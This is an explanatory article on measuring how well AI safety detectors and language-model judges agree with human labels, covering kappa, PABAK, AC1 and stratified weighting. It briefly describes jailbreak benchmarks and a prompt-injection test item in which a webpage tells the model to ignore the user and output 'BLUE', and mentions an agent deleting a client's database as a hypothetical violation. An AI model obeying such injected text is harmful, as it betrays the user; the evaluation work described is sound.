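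In their account of the audit, the researchers don't mention any medical or records-management training for "the human annotator" who supplied the reference labels. Identifying the invented disclosures doesn't require such training, because anyone can check them by reading the response. It is harder to judge whether a doctor's office may name one patient while answering a pharmacy's question about another, and a privacy specialist might have agreed with the detector on some of the 52 false alarms in the medical set.

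Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found a more specific cause. They trained a language model on clinical notes and tested whether its output revealed patients' sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression. Their detector, GPT-5, judged each generated note. One of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 notes without seeing the detector's verdicts.

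The detector missed no disclosures, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. Fifteen of the 19 false alarms rested on symptoms alone, with no named diagnosis or telltale medication. In these cases the detector was following its prompt, which said to count symptoms attributed to the patient as positive, along with any diagnosis a reader could "reasonably guess". The annotator was instructed to judge only whether the note describes the patient as having the diagnosis.

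Ignoring verdicts based only on symptoms would have raised precision from 63% to 88% but lowered recall from 100% to 91%. The sample contained 18 of these verdicts, and three were correct. Without them, the detector would have made 29 correct flags, raised four false alarms and missed three violations.

Ronaghi and colleagues avoided this trade-off by reading all the symptom-only verdicts in their main data, after a small validation sample showed that these flags needed checking. They overturned 890 of 1,084 verdicts on generated notes (82%), almost the same share as in the sample (15 of 18, or 83%). They also checked 186 symptom-only labels on the patients' real notes and reversed 118.

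Borderline cases also account for some false alarms. On the separate ScopeBench set, which had five annotators, the detector flagged nine cases that the majority judged not to be violations. Caldwell and colleagues found that one or two annotators had also seen a violation in eight of the nine.

### Choosing which error to accept

Researchers sometimes accept false alarms to avoid missing violations. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their detector, which combines several language-model steps, judged safe 16.4% of the responses that humans had labeled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those labeled safe. They tuned it to keep the first figure low because they considered missing a hazardous response the more serious error for safety.

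Even so, the detector missed about one hazardous response in six. Accepting many false alarms doesn't guarantee near-perfect recall, particularly when jailbreaks produce responses in code, fiction or other unusual formats. The reference labels also have limits, because nine people labelled the first 40 of the 859 responses but a single reviewer labelled the rest.

The detector's error rates on the calibration set can't apply to the whole benchmark. A detector that flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but the benchmark's reported unsafe rates are 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for jailbreaks. The detector must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the calibration set. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise estimates. They rely more on comparisons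 between models, which helps if the detector makes similar errors on every model, but they acknowledge that it may not.

Other detectors raise few false alarms but miss many violations. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares safety detectors on 35,508 responses to Chinese-language questions. WildGuard flagged only 3.13% of safe responses but had low recall. The highest recall of any detector was 63.52%. High recall with many false alarms is common in the checks described here, but an evaluator can't assume that a new detector will err toward false alarms rather than missed violations.

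### Screening records and measuring rates

Over-flagging does least harm when a person reviews every flag before anyone acts on it, but review takes time. *MAADBench* (2026) lists labelling times from earlier benchmarks of agent records. In one, experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 records, or about 27.5 minutes per record. In another, one main annotator and four rounds of verification took about 115 minutes of work per record.

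If each review takes 27.5 minutes, checking all 1,041 flags in the 1% row of the table above would take about 477 hours and find 100 violations, at almost five hours each. Reading all 10,000 records would take nearly 4,600 hours, so the detector would save about 90% of the work even though about nine in ten of its flags are false. Five hours would be easily justified to find out that an agent had deleted a client's database, but far too long to find a slightly rude email.

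Evaluators can also shorten the review by requiring the detector to quote its evidence. Ronaghi and colleagues' reviewer judged the quoted symptoms for each verdict, which must have been much quicker than reading whole notes. Quoted evidence makes false alarms quicker to reject, but it doesn't help evaluators check the records that the detector left unflagged, which nobody reads.

Before the changes at MagicSchool, the detectors had produced 140,000 flags in six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. Reading them all at one minute each would have taken over 2,300 hours. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore decided that analysts' attention was the scarce resource and accepted a greater risk of missing violations. They could accept that risk because their detectors review conversations afterwards and other safeguards operate in real time. They say the unanimity rule would not suit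 front-line moderation.

When the flags go directly into a published violation rate, as they do in ScopeBench, false alarms can distort that rate badly. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, a model that breaks the rules in 1% of records would appear to break them in 10.4%, and a model that never breaks them would appear to do so in 9.5%. The two models would look similar, although most of the first figure and all of the second would come from false alarms.

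*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, which estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only a tenth. The researchers therefore tune their prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set minimum, which is the opposite of the MLCommons benchmark's priority. Evaluators can also correct an inflated estimate afterwards if they know the detector's error rates well enough.

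Automatic blocking is difficult because missed violations and false alarms both affect users immediately. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its detector wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would turn away about 10,000 legitimate requests, with no reviewer to catch the mistakes first.

A developer may still prefer a detector that raises false alarms to one that misses violations. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad detector for biology requests, and explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release. It acknowledges in its developer guide that the automatic checks sometimes stop benign technical work. Requests on the affected topics can fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a false alarm often results in a weaker answer rather than none.

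## What does Cohen's kappa add, and why does it fall when violations are rare?

Two people who rarely flag anything will agree about most records even if they flag at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa to correct for this chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement between two labellers with the agreement expected if each flagged the same share of records but chose them at random.

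### From agreement to kappa

On the 100 ScopeBench records, the detector and the expert gave the same verdict 86 times, so their observed agreement is 0.86. Suppose the detector had instead flagged 50 records at random. The expert called 36% of the records violations, so the two would agree on a violation in 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18 of the records and on a clean record in 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32. The sum, 0.50, is the chance agreement. Kappa is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the detector covers:

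kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.72

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse. A detector that flags every record, or none, always has a kappa of 0, although flagging every record gives an F1 above 0.

The same result comes straight from the counts:

kappa = 2 × (correct flags × correct clearances − false alarms × misses) ÷ (flagged × clean + violations × unflagged)

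"Flagged" and "unflagged" are the detector's totals, and "violations" and "clean" are the expert's. For ScopeBench, kappa is 3,600 ÷ (50 × 64 + 36 × 50), or 3,600 ÷ 5,000.

Chance agreement is 0.50 because of how the records were sampled. When the detector flags half the records in a sample, random flagging at that rate would agree with the expert half the time on average, whatever the expert decides. Weighting the sample to match the full set's proportions gives a kappa of about 0.79.

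*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) notes that Cohen also recommended dividing kappa by the highest value that the two labellers' totals allow. Most later work left out this step, which is better for checking a detector. With 50 flags from the detector and 36 from the expert, the two must disagree on at least 14 records. They disagreed on exactly 14, so the corrected kappa would be a perfect 1. Any detector with no misses would get the same score, however many false alarms it raised, unless it flagged everything.

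### A judge that agreed often and found little

For *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) wrote 18 short items to test whether a language model can tell an instruction from text that it should only quote or describe. In one, the user wants a summary of a webpage that contains an instruction to ignore the user and output "BLUE". Three small models answered each item, giving 54 responses. Reynolds labelled them all, and then a language-model judge, given a description of the expected behaviour, labelled them too.

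On safety risk, the judge agreed with Reynolds 72.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Reynolds gave 43 of the 54 responses the same label, so a judge that always gave that label would have agreed with Reynolds 79.6% of the time. The judge did not match Reynolds's label on any of the 11 responses that Reynolds marked as risky. With a yes/no label, kappa could not then have been above 0, so the label must have had more than two values, and the judge must have given some of the 11 a different risk label from Reynolds's.

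It is worth checking kappa against the score of a constant answer, because a judge can beat chance without beating that score. On task success, the judge agreed with Reynolds 66.7% of the time, exactly what always giving the same answer would have scored, yet kappa was 0.26. Kappa was positive because it compares the judge with a random labeller that uses each label as often as the judge did, and that labeller would have scored only about 55% here.

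The highest kappa, 0.79, was for refusals. Only two of the 54 responses were refusals. The judge found both, but it also labeled one other response a refusal when Reynolds did not. If it had also missed one of the two refusals, kappa would have dropped to 0.48.

Reynolds calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 18 items, because three responses to the same item are not independent. The interval for safety risk runs from −0.09 to 0.33, so the pilot can't show whether the judge did better than random labelling. One person, who also wrote the items, provided the labels, and 18 of the responses the judge graded were its own. Still, the judge's failure to match any of the 11 risky responses is hard to dismiss, because the judge had been given the expected behaviour.

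Reynolds then repeated the exercise with other judges. The best one agreed with Reynolds on task success 77.8% of the time, well above the constant answer, but it never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 responses. A judge can improve its overall agreement by never using a label that it applies poorly, so even a result above both benchmarks should be checked label by label.

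### The same detector at different violation rates

Suppose a detector misses nothing and wrongly flags a fixed share of clean records. Call the prevalence p and the false-alarm rate f. As shares of all records, correct flags are p, misses are 0, false alarms are f(1 − p) and correct clearances are (1 − f)(1 − p). Putting these into the count formula and cancelling the factor (1 − p), which appears in every term, leaves:

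kappa = 2p(1 − f) ÷ [2p + f(1 − 2p)]

The table uses ScopeBench's weighted false-alarm rate of 9.5%.

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 91.0% | 82.4% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, and observed agreement falls by less than five percentage points. Kappa falls mainly because chance agreement rises. At 1% prevalence, nearly all records are clean and the detector leaves most unflagged, so random verdicts at the same flagging rate would match the expert's 88.8% of the time. The detector improves on that by 1.8 percentage points out of a possible 11.2.

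F1 falls almost as far as kappa. Both fall, as precision does, because false alarms come to outnumber correct flags. When violations are rare and the detector misses none, kappa is about 0.5 if the false-alarm rate is twice the prevalence. To reach a kappa of 0.8 at 1% prevalence, such a detector could wrongly flag only about one clean record in 200.

A kappa from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another with a different violation rate. Kappa also depends on how an evaluator samples a single dataset. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared the diagnosis codes on 4,008 hospital records with a careful review of the patients' charts. Kappa for hypertension was 0.72 in the whole set and 0.82 in a sample where half the records had the hypertension code. Most of the coding errors were omissions, so they were on records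 without the code, which made up a smaller share of the balanced sample. ScopeBench's errors were all on flagged records, so balancing lowered its kappa instead.

### How kappa relates to F1 and the Matthews correlation

The closeness of kappa and F1 in the bottom rows is not a coincidence. When correct clearances vastly outnumber everything else, the number of clean records and the number of unflagged records are both almost equal to the number of correct clearances. Replace all three with the same large number in the count formula, and it cancels:

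kappa ≈ 2 × correct flags ÷ (flagged + violations) = F1

George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild made this point in 2005 about searches in which nobody can count the negatives, and *F-measure* (2025), a statistics post, shows it numerically. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) proves that kappa always rises toward F1, its upper limit, as the number of correct clearances grows. If the ScopeBench expert had labelled another thousand unflagged records and found them all clean, kappa would have risen from 0.72 to 0.83, just below the F1 of 0.84.

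Adding clean records lowered kappa in the previous table but not here, because the false-alarm rates behave differently. In the table the rate stays at 9.5%, so every thousand clean records add 95 false alarms. Here, a thousand extra clearances add no false alarms, which reduces the rate from 22% to about 1%. Rarity lowers kappa only if false alarms increase in proportion to the number of clean records.

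Carpentier and colleagues studied scans, on which radiologists mark abnormalities but don't list the healthy places. Two radiologists read full-body scans of 84 children. They agreed on 173 lesions and disagreed on another 76, which only one of them marked. If there were no places that both left unmarked, kappa would be −0.13. It is 0.79 if each child has 17 possible sites, and it approaches 0.82 as the number of sites grows. An evaluator who asks annotators to mark every bad passage in a transcript has the same problem, because the number of passages they could have marked is arbitrary. F1 doesn't require that number. Kappa can also change with the unit. It rose to 0.92 when each child was classified simply as having a lesion or not, because disagreements about individual lesions disappeared.

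The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels, with a violation coded as 1 and a clean record as 0. If a detector has no misses, MCC is the square root of precision × specificity. For ScopeBench that is √(0.72 × 0.78), or 0.75. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that when one type of error is absent, the two measures are linked exactly:

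kappa = 2 × MCC² ÷ (1 + MCC²)

An MCC of 0.75 corresponds to a kappa of 0.72. In this situation, MCC and kappa always rank detectors in the same order and never differ by more than about 0.13. The gap is close to that maximum in the 1% row of the table, where MCC is 0.29 and kappa is 0.16. MCC also falls steeply as violations become rarer, from 0.91 in the 50% row to 0.29 in the 1% row, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

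Delgado and Tibau argue against kappa using classifiers that make both types of error. A classifier with one correct flag, one correct clearance, one false alarm and ten misses has a kappa of −0.14. With a hundred misses it is worse, but its kappa rises to −0.02, while MCC falls as expected, from −0.41 to −0.49. This is a real flaw, but it appears only when kappa is negative. When kappa is positive, adding misses or false alarms makes the numerator of the count formula smaller and the denominator larger, so kappa falls. The objection therefore has little practical force for any detector that does better than chance.

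### High agreement with low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the best-known complaint about kappa in 1990. Two labellers can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if one category dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through examples of 100 items each:

| Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
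|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the lower two rows, "no" is the rare answer, and the labellers hardly agree about when to use it. In the middle row, at least one labeller said no to 20 items, but both said no to only five of them. In the bottom row, each labeller said no to five items, and none were the same. Many researchers treat the low kappa in these rows as a malfunction, but if "no" meant "this record contains a violation", an evaluator would want to know about this disagreement.

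*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, reports an almost identical case. Two raters each approved 95.0% of the question-answer pairs and agreed on 90.4% of them, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. Each rater objected to about 5% of the pairs, and they disagreed on about 9.6%. Both can therefore have objected to only about 0.2% of the pairs, roughly what two people objecting at random would produce. *BanTMedQA* attributes the low kappa to the paradox but declines to claim high agreement beyond chance, which seems right. The dataset keeps only pairs that both raters approved, so the disagreements made it smaller but let no disputed answers in.

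In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from similar data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, which Zec and colleagues regard as misleading. Their published counts imply that at least one evaluator chose "community" for nine trials, but two evaluators chose it for only one of those nine, and all three for none. Nearly all the agreement was therefore on the common answer, "individuals".

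*AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, argues that kappa collapses when one label dominates, even if judges agree about the hard cases. Whether it does depends on how many errors the judges make relative to the number of rare cases. In Reynolds's pilot, 96% of responses shared one refusal label, yet kappa was 0.79 because the judge found both refusals and made only one mistake. Agreement is still harder to demonstrate when violations are rare, because a few errors that would hardly affect kappa with 50 violations can lower it sharply with two.

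Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can be higher when two labellers differ more in how often they use a category. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the labellers agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one labeller says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, and 0.26 when they say yes to 60 and 30. It is higher in the second example because the greater difference in rates lowers the agreement expected by chance. This effect is harder to defend than that of prevalence, and it gives a slightly higher kappa to detectors that make all their errors in one direction. The effect is small for ScopeBench, where kappa is 0.72 with 14 false alarms and would be 0.70 with seven false alarms and seven misses.

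### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who see the fall as a defect usually keep kappa's formula but change how chance agreement is calculated. Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes it at one half for a yes/no label, so PABAK equals 2 × observed agreement − 1. Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two labellers' flagging rates. This value is never more than one half and approaches zero as flags become rare, whereas kappa's chance agreement approaches one.

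At 1% prevalence, a detector that never flags anything agrees with the expert on 99% of records. Its PABAK is 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. For AC1, q is 0.5% and chance agreement is about 1%, so the result is 0.99. The table compares this detector with the one from the earlier calculations.

| Detector at 1% prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 99.0% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
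| Catches every violation, 9.5% false-alarm rate | 90.6% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Both alternatives score the useless detector above the one that finds every violation. They follow raw agreement closely, so they mislead in the same way accuracy does. Kappa ranks the two detectors correctly. It gives the useful one a low score, which is perhaps fair because nine in ten of its flags are false.

In the hospital data, for example, 3.74% of patients had weight loss according to the chart reviews, but the diagnosis codes recorded it for only about one in eight of them. Under coding guidelines, staff are supposed to leave such conditions out. Chen and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.93 for weight loss and a kappa of 0.19. Anyone relying on the PABAK would conclude that the codes identify weight loss very well, although they miss most cases.

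A minimum score for PABAK can therefore be easy to meet. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which evaluates simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as evidence of strong agreement between its language-model judge and human annotators. For a yes/no label, that requires at least 85% agreement. A judge that always answered "no" would pass if the true answer was "yes" in at most 15% of cases.

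Zec and colleagues suggest always using AC1. Silveira and Siqueira compared eleven measures on every possible two-by-two table of up to 68 observations, more than a million in all, and judged AC1 and an older measure, G, to be the best. But G is the same as PABAK for a yes/no label, and they had chosen it as their benchmark, so measures that follow raw agreement were likely to do well. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage in small studies. It also reports Werner Vach and Oke Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of chance and so measures something different from kappa, rather than being a corrected version of it.

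AC1 also depends on prevalence, because its chance term is calculated from q, which is how often the labellers use each category. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) wrongly describes the term as unaffected by this frequency. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language models looked for debt terms in company filings. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, the estimated share of positive filings rose from about 22% to 25%. Kappa rose for all six pairs of models and AC1 fell for all six, though the changes were tiny, at most 0.016.

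AC1 is less misleading if the study also reports misses. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) chose AC1 because relevant papers are rare among search results, but it also counts "lost evidence", the relevant papers that a model wrongly excludes. That count would reveal a model that excluded everything, because all the relevant papers would be lost. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, relies more heavily on AC1. Kappa was 0.000 for some of its tasks because one annotator had given every item the same label, and the researchers cite AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The annotators did agree on most items, but when one of them never uses the second label, there is no evidence that they would agree about when it applies.

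### Two studies that chose differently

Researchers in two 2026 studies made opposite choices about kappa because of class imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbots and psychosis, chose kappa over F1 because its researchers considered kappa robust to imbalance. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, considered kappa unreliable under imbalance and reported PABAK and AC1 instead.

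They mean different things by "robust." A judge can't get a high kappa by always giving the common answer, but kappa still changes with how common violations are, even if the judge's error rates stay fixed. For the mostly negative ratings that the psychosis researchers expected, F1 would have worked about as well, since the two measures converge when positives are rare. Kappa is more clearly better when positives are common. If 80% of responses were violations, a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.

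The study used seven yes/no questions to assess each of 64 responses, and kappa varied widely between questions. One judge reached 1.00 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, while the majority vote of three judges reached only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. The researchers suggest that embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible. Part of the gap could also be due to differences in how often the answer to each question was "yes".

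Zhao and colleagues measured agreement to check their data rather than to score a detector. They wanted pairs of answers that differed in presentation but not in substance, so two annotators judged whether each of 200 pairs was equivalent. The annotators agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both judged 183 equivalent. PABAK was 0.84 and AC1 was 0.918. At least one annotator rejected each of the other 17 pairs, but both rejected only one, so kappa would have been between 0.07 and 0.10. Such a low kappa would not undermine the 183 joint approvals, which matter most for the researchers' purpose, but it would have shown that these annotators could not reliably identify pairs that were not equivalent.

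Dropping kappa made no difference for the set that supports the study's main claim. The annotators agreed on all 100 pairs, so kappa would have been 1.00 even though they placed 91 of the pairs in one category.

### Verbal labels

A kappa of 0.72 is "substantial" on the most commonly used scale, which Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977 and which gives that label to values from 0.61 to 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended their scale as a useful guideline but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Other scales use different cutoffs. The table applies three scales collected by Silveira and Siqueira to the detector with no misses and a 9.5% false-alarm rate.

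| Prevalence | Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |
| 20% | 0.79 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 5% | 0.49 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 1% | 0.16 | Slight | Poor | Poor |

One detector's label drops from "almost perfect" to "slight" as violations become rarer, even though its error rates stay the same. A given kappa gets the same label at every prevalence, regardless of the consequences of a miss or a false alarm.

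The labels are applied inconsistently even within a single scale. The psychosis study calls the kappa of 0.80 between its two human raters both "almost perfect" and "substantial". The ScopeBench detector's 0.72 would be "moderate" by the labels in *AdversaBench*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. The AC1 of the detector that never flags anything would be "almost perfect" on their scale.

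### Kappa when one labeller is the reference

Chen and colleagues follow a medical convention that uses kappa for studies without a gold standard. Under that convention, an audit that treats the expert as the reference doesn't need kappa.

Kappa still has a sensible meaning there, even if the expert never guesses, because chance agreement is also the agreement expected from a detector that flags the same number of records at random. A kappa near zero means the detector chooses records almost no better than that. Accuracy can still be high in this case, and so can F1 when violations are common.

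Kappa is less useful for comparing detectors, because it measures each one against random flagging at that detector's own rate. Like F1, it also treats false alarms and missed violations almost alike. A different detector that raised no false alarms on the ScopeBench sample but missed 14 of the 36 violations would have a kappa of 0.67, not far from the tested detector's 0.72.

To address the paradox, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately. With an expert as the reference, these are the F1 for violations and the F1 for clean records, which were 84% and 88% in ScopeBench. If 1% of records contained violations, a detector that never flagged anything would score 0% and 99.5%, so its failure would be obvious without any correction for chance.

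## How does a stratified sample change the numbers?

Weighting gives a sample with fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged records the same mix as the full set. Statisticians call each group with its own sample a stratum. Every labelled record gets a sampling weight, the number of records in the full set that it stands for:

sampling weight = records in the stratum ÷ records labelled from that stratum

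### The ScopeBench table for all 1,213 records

The ScopeBench expert labelled 50 of the 331 flagged records and 50 of the 882 unflagged ones. Each flagged record in the sample therefore has a weight of 331 ÷ 50, or 6.62, and each unflagged one has a weight of 882 ÷ 50, or 17.64. Multiplying each sample count by its weight gives an estimate of that count in the full set.

| | Count in the sample | Weight | Estimate for the full set |
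|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 36 | 6.62 | 238 |
| False alarms | 14 | 6.62 | 93 |
| Misses | 0 | 17.64 | 0 |
| Correct clearances | 50 | 17.64 | 882 |
| Total | 100 | | 1,213 |

Medical statisticians make the same calculation when doctors verify only some patients' test results. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes it as multiplying each cell of the table by the inverse of its verification rate. In its example, doctors verified 109 of the 111 patients with one combination of results, so a count of 8 becomes 8.146 and a count of 101 becomes 102.85. It is best not to round these counts until the end of the calculation.

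The usual formulas then apply to the weighted counts:

| Measure | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 36% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 92% |
| Precision | 72% | 72% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 78% | 90.5% |
| F1 | 84% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The expert agreed with the detector on 72% of the flagged records and 100% of the unflagged ones. The sample has equal numbers of each, so its accuracy is 86%. In the full set, 73% of the records are unflagged, so accuracy is closer to 100%. Specificity also rises, because scaling the counts to the full set increases the correct clearances from 50 to 882 but the false alarms only from 14 to 93.

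Kappa rises less than specificity because chance agreement also increases, from 50% to 64%. Kappa equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). Weighting cuts observed disagreement from 14% to 7.6% and chance disagreement from 50% to 36%, so the ratio falls from 0.28 to 0.21.

The weights have to be applied to the counts before the measures are calculated. Within each half of the sample, flagged or unflagged, the detector gives every record the same verdict, so its kappa is 0. Any average of the two kappas would therefore be 0, however good the detector is.

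*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) shows the correct procedure for kappa with more than two strata. A language model produced 552 reference labels for whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, and a clinician checked 32 of them. The researchers divided the 552 cases into four groups by whether each of two matching programs agreed with the reference label. The groups made up 82.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% and 4.0% of the cases, but each supplied about a quarter of the sample. A sampled case from the largest group therefore counts about 20 times as much as one from the smallest.

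The researchers put weighted values into the usual formula for kappa. Weighted agreement is the total weight of the cases on which clinician and reference agree, divided by the total weight of all cases. Weighted chance agreement is calculated from how often the clinician and the reference each use each label, after weighting. The researchers point out that a kappa from the raw counts would measure agreement only on their stratified sample.

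### Which measures move

Weighting doesn't change precision when the evaluator samples only by verdict, because all flagged records have the same weight and it cancels: (36 × 6.62) ÷ (50 × 6.62) is still 72%. This is true whatever share of the full set the detector flagged.

The weight no longer cancels out of precision if the evaluator samples some flags more heavily than others. Suppose one model has 50 flagged records and another has 250, and the expert labels 25 from each. If 20 of the 25 flags are correct for the first model and 10 of the 25 for the second, raw precision is 60%. Each labeled flag represents two flagged records for the first model and ten for the second, so weighted precision is about 47%.

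Recall and F1 stayed the same in ScopeBench only because there were no misses to weight. A single miss would have lowered the raw recall to 36 ÷ 37, or 97%, and the weighted recall to 238 ÷ 256, or 93%, because the weighting would have counted it as about 18 misses.

The next table extends this to more misses. For comparison, the last column gives the recall that Cronin and Vickers calculated for their scan example, in which 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy.

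| Misses found in the unflagged sample | ScopeBench, raw recall | ScopeBench, weighted recall | ScopeBench, weighted F1 | Scan example, weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 97% | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% | 72% | 57% |

Recall falls faster in the scan example, even though each miss there stands for only ten patients, because the effect of a miss depends on its weight relative to the estimated number of correct flags. That number is about 67 in the scan example and 238 in ScopeBench. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study found no misses and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but one miss would have reduced this to 70%.

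The problem is worse when violations are rare. The invented detector from earlier flags 670 of 10,000 records, catching 180 violations and missing 20. If an expert labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records, each unflagged record in the sample represents about 187 unflagged records overall. The sample will usually contain no misses, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. If it contains one, the estimate drops to around 49%. The true recall is 90%, so a sample like this is unlikely to give a close estimate.

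The recall estimate is steadier when it is based on more misses. Cronin and Vickers cite a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients that found 32 misses and reported a recall of 65%. With 25 misses, the recall would have risen only to 68%, and with 40 it would have fallen only to 62%.

### When weighting changes the verdict on a detector

In ScopeBench, weighting makes the detector look slightly better or leaves it unchanged on every measure in the table, but weighting can also make a detector look worse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors that search agent records for flaws in the tests themselves. One looks for tasks that don't specify the required answer format clearly enough. People reviewed 163 of 895 records, sampling flagged records at a higher rate. In that sample, the GPT-5.4 version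 of the detector had 14 correct flags, 24 false alarms, 6 misses and 119 correct clearances.

| Measure | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 93% |
| Precision | 37% | 37% |
| Recall | 70% | 25% |
| Specificity | 83% | 97% |
| F1 | 48% | 30% |

The detector appears to find most of the flaws based on the raw counts, but only a quarter of them after weighting. The published figures are consistent with a sample in which people reviewed every flagged record and about one in seven of the unflagged ones. In such a sample, weighting leaves the 14 correct flags at 14 but raises the six misses to about 41. Accuracy still rises because most of the records added by weighting are ones the detector correctly left unflagged.

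The weighted recall has a 95% interval from 13% to 51%, and even the top of that range is well below 70%. The reviewers could also see the detectors' output. If this influenced them, it probably made them more likely to agree with the detectors, so the true recall could be even lower.

Mohl and colleagues also report a "quadratic-weighted kappa". Its weights make large disagreements on a graded scale count more than small ones, and are unrelated to sampling. On the study's 0-to-3 severity scale, a detector that gives a 1 where the reviewer gave a 2 is penalized only slightly, even though it has missed a violation under the study's yes/no cutoff. This may help explain why the detector scored 0.74 on this measure despite its low recall.

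### MUSE and DepthBenchCAD

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) validated a detector that sorts chatbots' answers to harmful requests into five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. Most answers were refusals, so the researchers sampled by the detector's label. The usable sample had 50 answers labelled as full compliance, 50 as partial compliance and 40 with other labels.

At the strictest boundary, which separates full compliance from everything else, weighting raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.67 and accuracy from about 84% to 98%. Precision stayed at 0.58 because all 50 answers labelled as full compliance had the same weight.

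The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the weighted figures imply that only 2% or 3% of the answers were fully compliant. A detector that never reported full compliance would have been about 97% accurate. The figures also imply a weighted recall of about 80%, compared with the raw 94%. The detector missed only two of the 31 answers that the human annotators considered fully compliant, but each missed answer represents more answers than a correctly flagged one does.

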